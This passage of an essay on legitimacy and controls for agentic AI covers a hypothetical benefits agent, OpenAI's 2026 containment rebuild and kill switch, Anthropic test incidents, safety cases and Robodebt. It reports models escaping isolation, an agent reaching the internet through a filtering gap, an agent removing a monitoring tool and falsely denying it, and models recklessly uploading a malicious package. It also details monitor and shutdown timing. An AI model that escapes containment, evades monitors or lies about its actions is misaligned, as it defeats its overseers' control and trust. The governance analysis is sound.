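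The ratings support this only weakly. Non-domination is strained or failing in five of the six cases and legitimacy in four, but accountability, the power to correct and resilience are each strained or failing in three. Changing one rating could bring legitimacy level with those three. A single analyst developed the framework and made all the ratings, and Rost acknowledges that others could disagree about borderline cases. The voluntary commitments also combine the most capable systems with the weakest institutions, so the comparison cannot show which of these causes the strain. The nuclear case is only an analogy. Rost presents the results as hypotheses for other analysts to test.

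The sentencing case may be the most relevant to the benefits agency. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, yet Rost rates both legitimacy and non-domination as strained because its maker keeps the method secret and defendants have little opportunity to challenge it. Legislators could address both problems by requiring disclosure and creating a right to contest the score. A public body can therefore have a legitimacy problem even when its software is simple enough to understand.

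### Can AI make a bureaucracy more legitimate?

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) start from Weber's view of bureaucracy as a machine for carrying out the law. Officials follow written procedures, keep records and answer to superiors, in a chain that ends with elected politicians. Schmitz and Bryson argue that software can make this chain easier to see if it applies rules consistently and records every step. For example, an agency can require its AI agent to log the evidence for every request, whereas a human caseworker may never write down the hunch that led her to stop a payment.

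The danger is what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", where responsibility disappears because people treat the AI system as the one responsible. They reject the idea that it could be. Officials respond to the prospect of demotion or dismissal, but an operator can delete or rewrite whatever makes a program respond to penalties. They would treat AI as part of the institution's structure, like its filing system or its written procedures, and set three conditions for using it:

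- Clear and just lines of human accountability must remain.
- The people who work with the system must be able to verify that it functions correctly.
- The system must not reduce the bureaucracy's ability to carry out the law legitimately or to provide long-term stability.

The flawless agent would fail the first condition because no official is responsible for its power. The original benefits agent has trouble meeting the second. Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can check a system's output without understanding its internal workings, for example by reading two documents to see whether the system found the points in dispute. This works when the official has the documents, but a caseworker looking at incomplete travel data cannot tell that the claimant came home. The experiments with programmers also suggest that reviewers miss many errors even when they have the evidence. Schmitz and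 Bryson's argument is conceptual, and they do not test it on a working agency.

The third condition may conflict with efficiency. *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (Vredenburgh, 2023) compares AI systems to officials who are indifferent to the people in each case. Schmitz and Bryson discuss the related worry that widespread use of such systems would replace the variety of moral outlooks among officials. Some caseworkers are strict and others lenient, and some will question an order or report wrongdoing. This variety makes decisions less consistent, but it also helps a bureaucracy resist extreme policies. If one system replaced most of the caseworkers, a minister who wanted to cut off thousands of people unlawfully would need far fewer officials to cooperate.

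## What it has cost to add controls after deployment

People who want control and records built in from the start usually argue that adding them later costs too much or does not work. These are separate claims, because a retrofit can be expensive and still succeed. Sharma, for example, warned business leaders without citing a case of either. OpenAI provided one in 2026, when it rebuilt the controls around its research models while still developing the models.

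### OpenAI's rebuild

#### From the July incident to the first pause

OpenAI already had isolated test environments and some monitoring when its models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards so the company could measure the full risk. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

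OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first repairs. The company stopped running its most capable models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, and engineers then examined each job to decide whether it could safely resume. Its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools.

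On 7 August, tests of an unreleased model, Astra, gave OpenAI another reason for caution. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and had paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "critical" rating on 1 September. The rating means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

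OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. It had also introduced a monitoring system in which software tracks a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in this system. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

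#### The September failure

The new monitoring had its first publicly known test on 20 September, when an agent in a training environment used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went out about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for roughly another two and a half hours until staff shut it down manually.

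OpenAI met its 30-minute target for alerts but still failed to stop the run promptly. More than nine-tenths of the delay came after the alert, whereas in the earlier worked example, the time taken to halt the agent barely affected how many actions got through. At that example's rate of one action every five seconds, an agent would take 144 actions before such an alert and 1,800 after it. OpenAI has not published this agent's actual rate.

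OpenAI responded with a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluations and any use of tools by the most capable models, and calls the missed shutdown a failed kill switch. OpenAI also abandoned training of the model involved and planned a new run with more alignment work. On 28 September it delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI wanted to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

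#### The controls in place by November

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running models across the company's research infrastructure and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, Control Room marks the job as stopped after a halt order. The software that runs the model then checks the job's permission at its next request for output and rejects the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software rejects every request from the jobs it covers.

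By then the system covered all research on frontier models, the most capable ones, and OpenAI was extending it to other research. Public services used a separate arrangement. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the stop works even if a researcher's program has no way to stop itself. This probably made the retrofit much easier. Engineers did not have to rewrite every research program, because every program already had to get a model's output from the same infrastructure. Placing the stop in that infrastructure also puts it beyond an agent's usual reach, which matters because an agent at the company had removed a monitoring tool and falsely denied it.

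OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before its public release. As 日本時事新聞 notes, models used by staff can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so at that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

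The company also had its strongest models attack the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists new paths to the internet among their findings. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for weaknesses, but some remained even after engineers had spent months on isolation.

### How much of the cost came from acting late

OpenAI said the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Its most specific figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored model.

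Monitoring a quarter of its inference would add 5% to OpenAI's total inference bill, and monitoring all of it would add 20%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August the company did not disclose what share it monitored, though a spokesperson said it would not pass the cost on to customers. By November OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in almost all their internal and external uses, so the total overhead has probably risen, unless monitoring has become cheaper.

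This figure is a poor measure of the cost of delay, because a company that had monitored its models from the beginning would pay for the same computing. Only some of OpenAI's other costs came from acting late.

| Cost to OpenAI | Would earlier design have avoided it? |
|---|---|
| Monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute monitored | No, this is a running cost of the control |
| Moving existing research jobs to more isolated environments | Mostly, since new jobs could have started there |
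| The two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Mostly, since OpenAI used it to strengthen its environments and extend its monitoring |
| The pause from 20 September to 1 October | Perhaps not, since it followed a fault in controls that OpenAI had already strengthened |
| The abandoned training run | Unclear, since the model might have needed more alignment work anyway |

The table leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, for which OpenAI's accounts give no monetary figure. For a benefits agency, harm to people outside the organisation could easily be the largest item. Engineers might add an approval gate in a fortnight, but claimants whose income the system had already stopped would go without that money in the meantime.

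### What the case cannot show

OpenAI rebuilt the controls on its research systems in about four and a half months, so controls can sometimes be added late. But OpenAI owned the models, the research programs and the infrastructure that ran them, and it could order its researchers to wait. The benefits agency rents its model, relies on a contractor for the software around it and connects both to an older payment system. The agency could stop using the agent tomorrow, but it would need the cooperation of at least two other organisations to rebuild it.

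Stan cites a related doubt about kill switches. Large models run across many data centres designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them. A central stop is therefore easier for research, where one company runs everything, than for a model that customers use around the world. In September California's governor ordered officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models and to test it regularly. The September failure suggests that testing the switch is at least as important as building it.

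OpenAI also decided for itself that the repair was good enough for training to resume on 1 October. Its internal safety advisers may review decisions at each stage, under the supervision of a committee of its foundation's board. Outside organisations examined the July incident, and third parties test the most capable models before release. But nobody outside the company has published a measurement of how often its agents escaped before and after the rebuild. OpenAI's disclosures show that it can stop a job in 35 seconds under conditions it chose, but not how the system would perform against a model trying to defeat it.

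No similar company built these controls early, so there is nothing to compare OpenAI's costs with. OpenAI did have some early controls, but some of them became inadequate as its models improved. It has described an internal model that spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions to publish some work, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI concluded that controls that check one action at a time are no longer enough for models that work for hours or weeks. A company that had perfected single-action checks in 2024 would also have had to rebuild them.

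The case for starting early is stronger for records. OpenAI found the June Medicare breach by searching logs of its past runs. If it had begun logging only after the July incident, it might never have learned what its agent did in June.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they did, but judged the behaviour misaligned because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their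 surroundings were real.

In OpenAI's July incident, models got around the controls that separated them from the outside world. Anthropic's models did not have to break out, because their test environments were already connected to it. The designers had intended the tests to be simulations, and their design may have been sound, but someone still has to set up each environment and can make a mistake at any time after the design is finished.

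A better architecture can make such mistakes less likely, for instance by making "no connection" the default, but it cannot rule them out as long as staff can change the settings. Automatic checks would help more. Before each test, software outside the model could try to reach the internet from inside the environment and cancel the test if it succeeded. The benefits agency could run a program every morning that requests an unapproved suspension for a fictitious claimant and raises an alarm if the payment system accepts it. Engineers can add such checks at any time, and would have to keep running them no matter how early they had built the controls.

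The two companies also drew different conclusions about pausing. The Next Web reports that just before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to slow down as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic's disclosures show that a developer's confidence in its safeguards depends on details that even a long report may not cover. They do not disprove its argument, since a pause in training would not have corrected a test environment's settings.

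### Earlier attempts to add missing protections

#### The cost of late software fixes

Software engineers have long taught that a fault becomes much more expensive to fix the later it is found. In a popular version of this rule, associated with the engineer Barry Boehm, a fix after delivery costs up to 100 times as much as one at the start. In 2001, Boehm and Victor Basili qualified the rule, saying the ratio was closer to five to one for small, non-critical systems.

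In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Tim Menzies, William Nichols and colleagues tested whether faults take longer to fix when they survive into later phases of a software project. They used records from 171 projects between 2006 and 2014, in which teams had logged when they introduced and removed each fault and how long the repair took. Some late fixes were slow, but late fixes did not take consistently or substantially more effort than fixes that teams made soon after introducing a fault.

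The result weakens the case for treating the rule as a law of software, but it does not settle the question for agentic systems. All the teams used the same disciplined method to plan and measure their work, so less careful teams might do worse. The records also came mainly from development and testing, and the study measured the time engineers spent on a repair. Adding a caseworker's approval to the benefits system might take as long in June as in January, but in June there would also be six months of suspensions to review.

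Adding a missing control can also change more of a system than fixing a typical fault. Correcting a wrong date format changes a few lines of code, but adding an approval gate to a payment system that cannot hold provisional records changes how the system works. Boehm and Basili suggested that good architecture could greatly reduce the rise in cost, even for large, critical systems. The developer may therefore not need every control at the start if every action passes through a single point where controls can be added later. OpenAI had such a point in its research infrastructure.

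#### Privacy by design

Privacy offers a precedent for demanding that a legal value be built into software. Ann Cavoukian, then privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed "privacy by design" in the 1990s and published seven principles for it in 2009. They require privacy to be part of a system's architecture and "not bolted on as an add-on, after the fact". Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz objected in *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011) that the principles were too vague to tell engineers what to build. They suggested starting by collecting as little data as possible.

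Article 25 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to take suitable measures to protect personal data. They must do so both at the design stage, when they decide how to process the data, and during processing, allowing for the state of technology and the cost. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines apply the same duties to older systems. If an organisation cannot make an older system comply, it may not use that system to process personal data.

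Regulators have sometimes forced companies to make the retrofits that privacy by design was meant to avoid. In November 2022 the Irish data protection regulator fined Meta €265 million under Article 25 of the GDPR, after outsiders had used Facebook's contact-search features to collect users' details in bulk. It also ordered Meta to bring its data processing into line with the law. Changing the features could not retrieve the details of about 533 million people that had already appeared online.

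Under an equivalent rule for agentic systems, the benefits agency would have to either add an approval gate to an agent that lacks one or stop using the agent. The rule would also make late compliance expensive enough for suppliers to prefer complying early. But people still argue over what counts as a suitable measure under Article 25, and a general duty to build in "control" would invite the same arguments.

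#### Security extensions to internet protocols

The domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, dates from 1983 and originally had no way to prove that an answer was genuine. Engineers published security extensions called DNSSEC in 1997 and a substantially revised version in 2005. The owner of a name signs its records, and the servers that look up names for users check the signatures. In the mid-2020s roughly a third of internet users relied on servers that checked signatures, but owners had signed only about 4% of names ending in .com.

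The main obstacle was weak incentives, not the mathematics. A signature protects nobody unless someone checks it, and checking achieves little while few website owners sign, so neither group has had much reason to go first. Mistakes in signing can also make a website unreachable, so owners who sign risk a visible failure in exchange for protection that visitors will not notice.

Web page encryption was also added to an existing system, but it spread much faster. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, reported in February 2020 that 81% of page loads worldwide used encryption, up from 58% in June 2017. Free certificates had removed most of the cost, browsers already supported encryption, and a few browser makers had begun to label unencrypted sites "not secure", so website owners had a reason to switch without waiting for anyone else.

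For agents, this suggests that controls are hardest to add after deployment when many independent organisations have to adopt them together. Suppose banks, hospitals and government departments all had to check a signed record of an agent's authority before accepting its requests. As with DNSSEC, each would gain little from checking until most agents carried such a record. Builders of these systems therefore have good reason to agree on a common format before millions of agents are in use. An approval gate inside a single organisation needs no such agreement, so the history of DNSSEC gives little reason to think it could not be added later.

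### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Reed and colleagues think regulators have a timing problem too. They argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI, and want regulation to become active instead of reactive. Requiring a safety case is one way to get a system examined earlier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

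A safety case starts with a claim, such as "no more than one in 10,000 suspensions by the benefits system will stop the income of someone who still qualifies". Its writers break this into smaller claims, such as that the travel data are complete, that caseworkers catch most remaining errors, and that the agency can halt suspensions quickly. They then supply evidence for each. A reviewer looks for gaps in the evidence and in the reasoning that connects it to the main claim.

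A safety-case rule requires a company to show that its system is safe enough before proceeding, whereas ordinarily the company may proceed until someone shows that the system is dangerous. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued similarly about OpenAI's August pause that slowing down should mean giving a developer enough time to meet a safety standard, not imposing a delay of fixed length. A fixed delay of two weeks, for example, may not match the time a particular repair needs.

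OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would have to demonstrate safety well before deployment, at a stage when the July models could already cause harm. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

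Whoever writes a safety case also has an interest in its conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments support third parties that can help with safety cases, and consider using the cases to check compliance with future regulation. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues also see them as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but list open questions about how to construct them.

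A safety case can go badly wrong when it is prepared late, as British military aviation has shown. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had been flying for more than 30 years when contractors and officials prepared its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They had little reason to expect a different answer, since the fleet was already in service and did not need their permission to fly.

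The benefits agency could fall into the same habit if it wrote its safety case after a year of suspensions. Before launch, it would need evidence that the travel data are complete, and a reviewer could ask for a list of every airport and ferry port whose records it receives. Someone comparing that list with a map might have noticed the missing airport while the claimant was still being paid.

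## Whether legitimacy can be added after deployment

Engineers can sometimes add controls to a system already in use, as OpenAI did in 2026. Gaining the right to use the system may be harder. Suppose the benefits agency lets its agent suspend payments for a year and only then asks Parliament to approve. One argument holds that approval would come too late. It has four premises:

1. Rightful power needs authorisation from the people subject to it, or justification to them.
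2. Authorisation counts only if those people could refuse.
3. Deployment creates dependence and vested interests, which remove the option of refusing.
4. Early design decisions fix who can see, challenge and change the system.

The conclusion is that a system deployed without legitimacy cannot gain it later. Different writers defend different premises of this argument, and Peter Kahl comes closest to defending all of it. He holds that governance cannot be an optional overlay on an agentic system if the system runs constantly and fast, and people depend on it and cannot leave it.

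The argument has a gap even if all four premises are true. Premise 1 allows either authorisation or justification, but premise 2 restricts only authorisation. An agency that never asked for consent could still try to justify its power to claimants afterwards. A defender can close the gap by demanding both, as Timcke (2025) does in an article on agentic AI and democracy, which holds that legitimate power to make decisions requires equality before the law, the consent of the governed and sufficient justification.

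### Who defends the premises

Premise 1 is close to Lazar's requirement that whoever governs must have the authority to do so.

Premise 2 has a long history in philosophy. In 1748 David Hume attacked the idea that people consent to a government by living under it. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship while asleep. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea. The philosopher A. John Simmons later set conditions for silence to count as consent. Among other things, people must know that their consent is being sought, have an easy way to object, and not face extremely harmful consequences if they do. A claimant who accepts automated checks because she would otherwise lose her income has not consented in this sense.

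Premise 4 follows the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in 1999 that the architecture of technology regulates people much as law does. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that such design choices may escape legislators' scrutiny. Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* describes how this happened in online communities. Running a server takes expertise, so the people who had it, and those who employed them, gained a lot of power. They then designed chat groups and forums with rigid permission hierarchies, which ordinary members could not change.

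### Collingridge's dilemma

Premise 3 draws on a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge's summary of this stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

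The second half of the dilemma is about entrenchment. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list several things that Collingridge thought made a technology hard to change. Competitors may all be trying to improve the same design, so nobody explores alternatives. Experts may defend a technology that the organisations paying them already favour. Large projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure are expensive to correct. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, emphasises the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

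In the agent's first month, the benefits agency could stop using it in an afternoon, but nobody there knows about the missing airport. Three years later, letters from claimants have made the fault obvious, but most of the caseworkers have left, the finance ministry has spent the expected savings, and the contractor is lobbying for a renewal.

### Objections to the premises

#### Power that people accepted later

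Many institutions began without proper authorisation and won acceptance afterwards. West German politicians drafted the country's constitution, the Basic Law, under Allied occupation in 1948 and 1949, and never put it to a referendum. The Bank of England began in 1694 as a private company that lent to the government, and Parliament nationalised it only in 1946. Many British companies traded for decades without a charter before an Act of 1844 let them incorporate by registering.

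In these cases, the people affected gained some power to change the institution, through their representatives, long after it began. German parliaments have amended the Basic Law more than 60 times, and citizens can bring complaints under it to a constitutional court. British statutes now determine what the Bank may decide. A defender of the argument can reply that acceptance does not make power rightful, but these changes went beyond acceptance.

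These examples also suffer from survivorship bias, since institutions that never won acceptance have often disappeared. Late authorisation also does not obviously excuse what an institution did before it. If Parliament approved the benefits agent after a year, claimants whose payments the agent had stopped during that year could still object that nobody had the right to let a machine make that decision.

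#### Refusal by one person or by many

No agency could let each claimant refuse fraud checks, because people committing fraud would refuse them. Taxes and courts also bind people who never had a chance to decline. If premise 2 means that every individual must be able to refuse, hardly any existing state is legitimate. Simmons accepts roughly that conclusion, but most people would rather reject the premise.

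A weaker version requires only that people can refuse a system together, for instance through a parliament that can vote it down. Collingridge similarly thought that learning by trial and error required groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling object that he did not explain how to decide who is affected, or how to give those people real influence.

This problem would be serious at the benefits agency. Most voters do not receive the benefit, and some would welcome a harsh system if it saved money. Collective refusal would therefore give the claimant little protection unless she also had a right to appeal as an individual.

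#### Trials with an expiry date

People can still refuse a system after it is deployed if the deployment ends automatically. From January to July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers for entering and leaving the city centre, then switched the system off. In September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring it back, although polls before the trial had shown most residents against it. Most of the neighbouring municipalities that held their own votes opposed the charge, but the government reintroduced it in 2007. The trial gave people a real chance to reject the charge, but it could not settle whose votes should count.

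Collingridge thought his dilemma could be overcome. He recommended keeping several options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and proceeding in small steps. This can mean giving up economies of scale. At the benefits agency, Parliament could authorise automatic suspensions for six months, and the payment system could reject them after that unless Parliament voted to renew the authorisation. The agency would have to pay for enough caseworkers to do the work without the agent, because otherwise Parliament would have little choice but to renew.

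Legislators may also renew temporary powers out of habit. The US Congress repeatedly extended surveillance powers that it had set to expire in 2005, and some lapsed only in 2020.

Even without expiry dates, societies often bring a technology under control after deploying it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about 40 years of experience with environmental and safety risks and finds many successes. For example, countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and later cleaned them up. Regulators did well when they already understood how a technology caused harm, when engineers could build precautions into a limited number of facilities, and when the risk came from research that public funders could pause. They had more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm, technologies whose effects depended on how people responded, and vaguely defined technologies.

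The article describes AI as vaguely defined. An agent that suspends benefit payments is much easier to define than AI in general, so this difficulty may not apply to it. It is harder to predict how the agency, its staff and claimants will respond to the agent.

#### Architecture that people can change

Premise 4 holds for only some design decisions. OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer that owns its infrastructure can rebuild much of it. It is harder to say whether the people affected can get it changed.

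Schneider proposes giving each online community a bot with administrative powers that follows a constitution written in ordinary language. Members could amend the constitution by vote, without needing a programmer to implement the change. Schneider reached this idea reluctantly, because an AI agent may respond differently to the same instructions at different times. The company that owns the platform could also override the community's rules with its own, so the design would give members more power than they have now, but only as much as the company allowed.

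*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) raises a different problem, that early design may leave too much undecided. A rule written in 2024 cannot anticipate everything an agent will decide in 2026, and an investigation in 2027 cannot undo what the agent did. The paper therefore calls for oversight that adapts while a system runs. On this view, even an agency that did everything properly before launch would have to keep justifying its use of the agent afterward.

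#### Institutions that arrive too early

If legitimacy has to come first, governments should create the institutions responsible for agents before anyone deploys one. But rules written that early may not suit the technology that follows. The UK's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of self-propelled road vehicles. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but a version of the rule applied to light motor cars until 1896. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, mentions that some early efforts to regulate cyber activities went too far.

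Early institutions can also favour established companies, because those companies employ many of the experts. If the benefits agency asked its contractor to help write the rules for automatic suspensions, the contractor's product might be the only one that could meet them.

Parliament can safely settle some questions early because their answers barely depend on the technology. These include whether claimants may appeal, who hears their appeals and whether payments continue during an appeal. Parliament could wait until after a trial to decide how much weight to give travel records.

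### Whether engineers can build legitimacy at all

Suppose two countries run identical copies of the benefits agent. One country's parliament has authorised automatic suspensions, while in the other a contractor switched them on without asking anyone. Only the first country's agency has a good claim to be using the agent legitimately. If parliament repealed the law, the agency would lose that claim even though the code had not changed.

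Legitimacy seems to belong to the relationship between an institution and the people subject to it. If so, nobody can engineer it into a system, before or after deployment. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) asks what should be under legitimate control, who should have a say, and how legitimate governance should come about. Testing software could not answer these questions, which also suggests that legitimacy is not a property of the software.

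The objection also weakens the case for acting early. If a parliament can take away a system's legitimacy without changing the code, it may be able to grant legitimacy the same way after deployment.

One reply is that design can supply the conditions a legitimate relationship needs. Kahl lists contestability, revisability, the capacity to halt and traceable responsibility. For the benefits claimant, the main conditions are reasons, appeal, revision and exit. Each depends on both software and an institution:

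| Condition | What engineers can build | What the institution must add |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A record of the rule and evidence behind each suspension | A duty to explain the decision, and a rule that an authorised body made |
| Appeal | A way to resume payments during an appeal, and access to the record for the reviewer | An impartial reviewer who can overturn the decision |
| Revision | Rules that staff can change without retraining the model | A body with the authority and the duty to change a bad rule |
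| Exit | A way to move a case to a caseworker | A right to ask for this, and enough caseworkers |

The engineering matters because an official cannot give the claimant an accurate reason if the software never recorded one. But a contractor could build everything in the middle column and still have no right to stop her payments. Exit is also limited in a public service. A claimant who asks for a caseworker instead of the agent is still subject to the same agency, and she cannot take her claim to a competitor.

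*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* identifies conditions further from the software. People need to be able to organise, power needs to be divided, and the public needs independent sources of information. Otherwise, a hundred claimants who came home through the missing airport might each appeal without learning about the others. A claimants' group or a journalist could connect their cases and show that the rule itself was wrong.

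### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple data-matching software to look for overpaid benefits. It compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, often by spreading the annual figure evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record would show $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat that average as her income while she was on benefits, and she would receive a bill unless she could prove otherwise. The benefits agent made a similar mistake when it treated a missing flight record as evidence of emigration.

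#### What officials knew

The scheme had no lawful basis. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official at another department had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015, during preparation of the cabinet submission for the scheme.

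Collingridge's dilemma therefore does not explain the launch. Officials may not have foreseen every harm, but lawyers could tell from the law and the proposed method that the scheme had a problem. An agency can check whether a scheme is within its legal powers before it has any experience of the technology.

#### Why appeals did not stop it

People could appeal their debts, but for years their appeals did not change the rule. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard the appeals, held in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these decisions, and the tribunal did not publish them, so most people with similar debts never heard of them.

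InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that when one woman's debt became a test case in the Federal Court, the department recalculated it from her actual income, which avoided a ruling on the whole scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. Australia had appeals, courts and an outside investigator, but officials kept them from stopping the scheme.

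According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop relying solely on averaged income until November 2019. This partly fits premise 3, since the scheme was hard to stop once it was in use, although a court case and public pressure eventually stopped it.

#### What repayment could repair

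The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The government later refunded or cancelled the debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people also received about $112 million in 2022, and that the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation in June 2026. Divided equally among the roughly 125,000 registered claimants, the $475 million would come to about $3,800 each. People who chose an individual assessment will not start receiving payments until about mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, which is over three times what it wrongfully recovered.

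Repaying people did not make the Robodebt scheme legitimate. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Repayment also did not settle the matter for everyone affected. One victim, who had lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning, told Michael West Media in *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) that she was angry that no official would face criminal charges.

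Parliament might have been able to make averaging lawful, perhaps even for past debts. But a new law could not have honestly justified the debts to people who owed nothing. An honest justification would have required Parliament to authorise a different scheme, such as one that checked what people had actually earned each fortnight.

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, explanations in plain language and rules that independent experts can examine. It also recommended that every new policy proposal in the budget process state whether it required a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. In March 2026 an independent MP was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions,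 according to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook opened in 2004, and its Oversight Board began taking cases in 2020, when more than 2.5 billion people used the service each month. The board's rulings on the few posts it reviews bind the company, now called Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. A trust funded by Meta pays for the board's work.

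Meta's Oversight Board has made the company apply its rules more carefully. In 2021 the board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. Facebook then set the suspension at two years and published rules for similar cases.

This does not answer the earlier criticism that better procedures cannot justify Meta's power to make the rules. Abiri supports that criticism by citing the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues that a corporation's authority does not come from the consent of the governed. Abiri also draws on Evelyn Douek's criticism that relying on Meta can limit the board's independence, its access to data and its influence on what happens after a ruling.

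These limits became visible in January 2025, when Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Oversight Board had no power to block the changes. In April it criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and asked the company to assess their effects on human rights.

Premise 3 helps explain Meta's position. By 2020, people who disliked the rules could leave Facebook, but they might lose contact with friends or customers who stayed, so continued use was weak evidence of consent. The board arrived late, but its greater weakness was that its authority came from the company. That would have been true even if the company had created the board in 2004.

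A legislature can impose duties that the company cannot withdraw, even years after deployment. Elected lawmakers in the European Union wrote the Digital Services Act 18 years after Facebook opened, and it began to apply to the largest platforms in 2023. Under the Act, Meta must give users reasons when it removes their posts. Users can also take disputes to certified outside bodies, although their decisions are not binding. The Act does not settle whether Meta should have so much power over public speech.

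### Public input into AI constitutions

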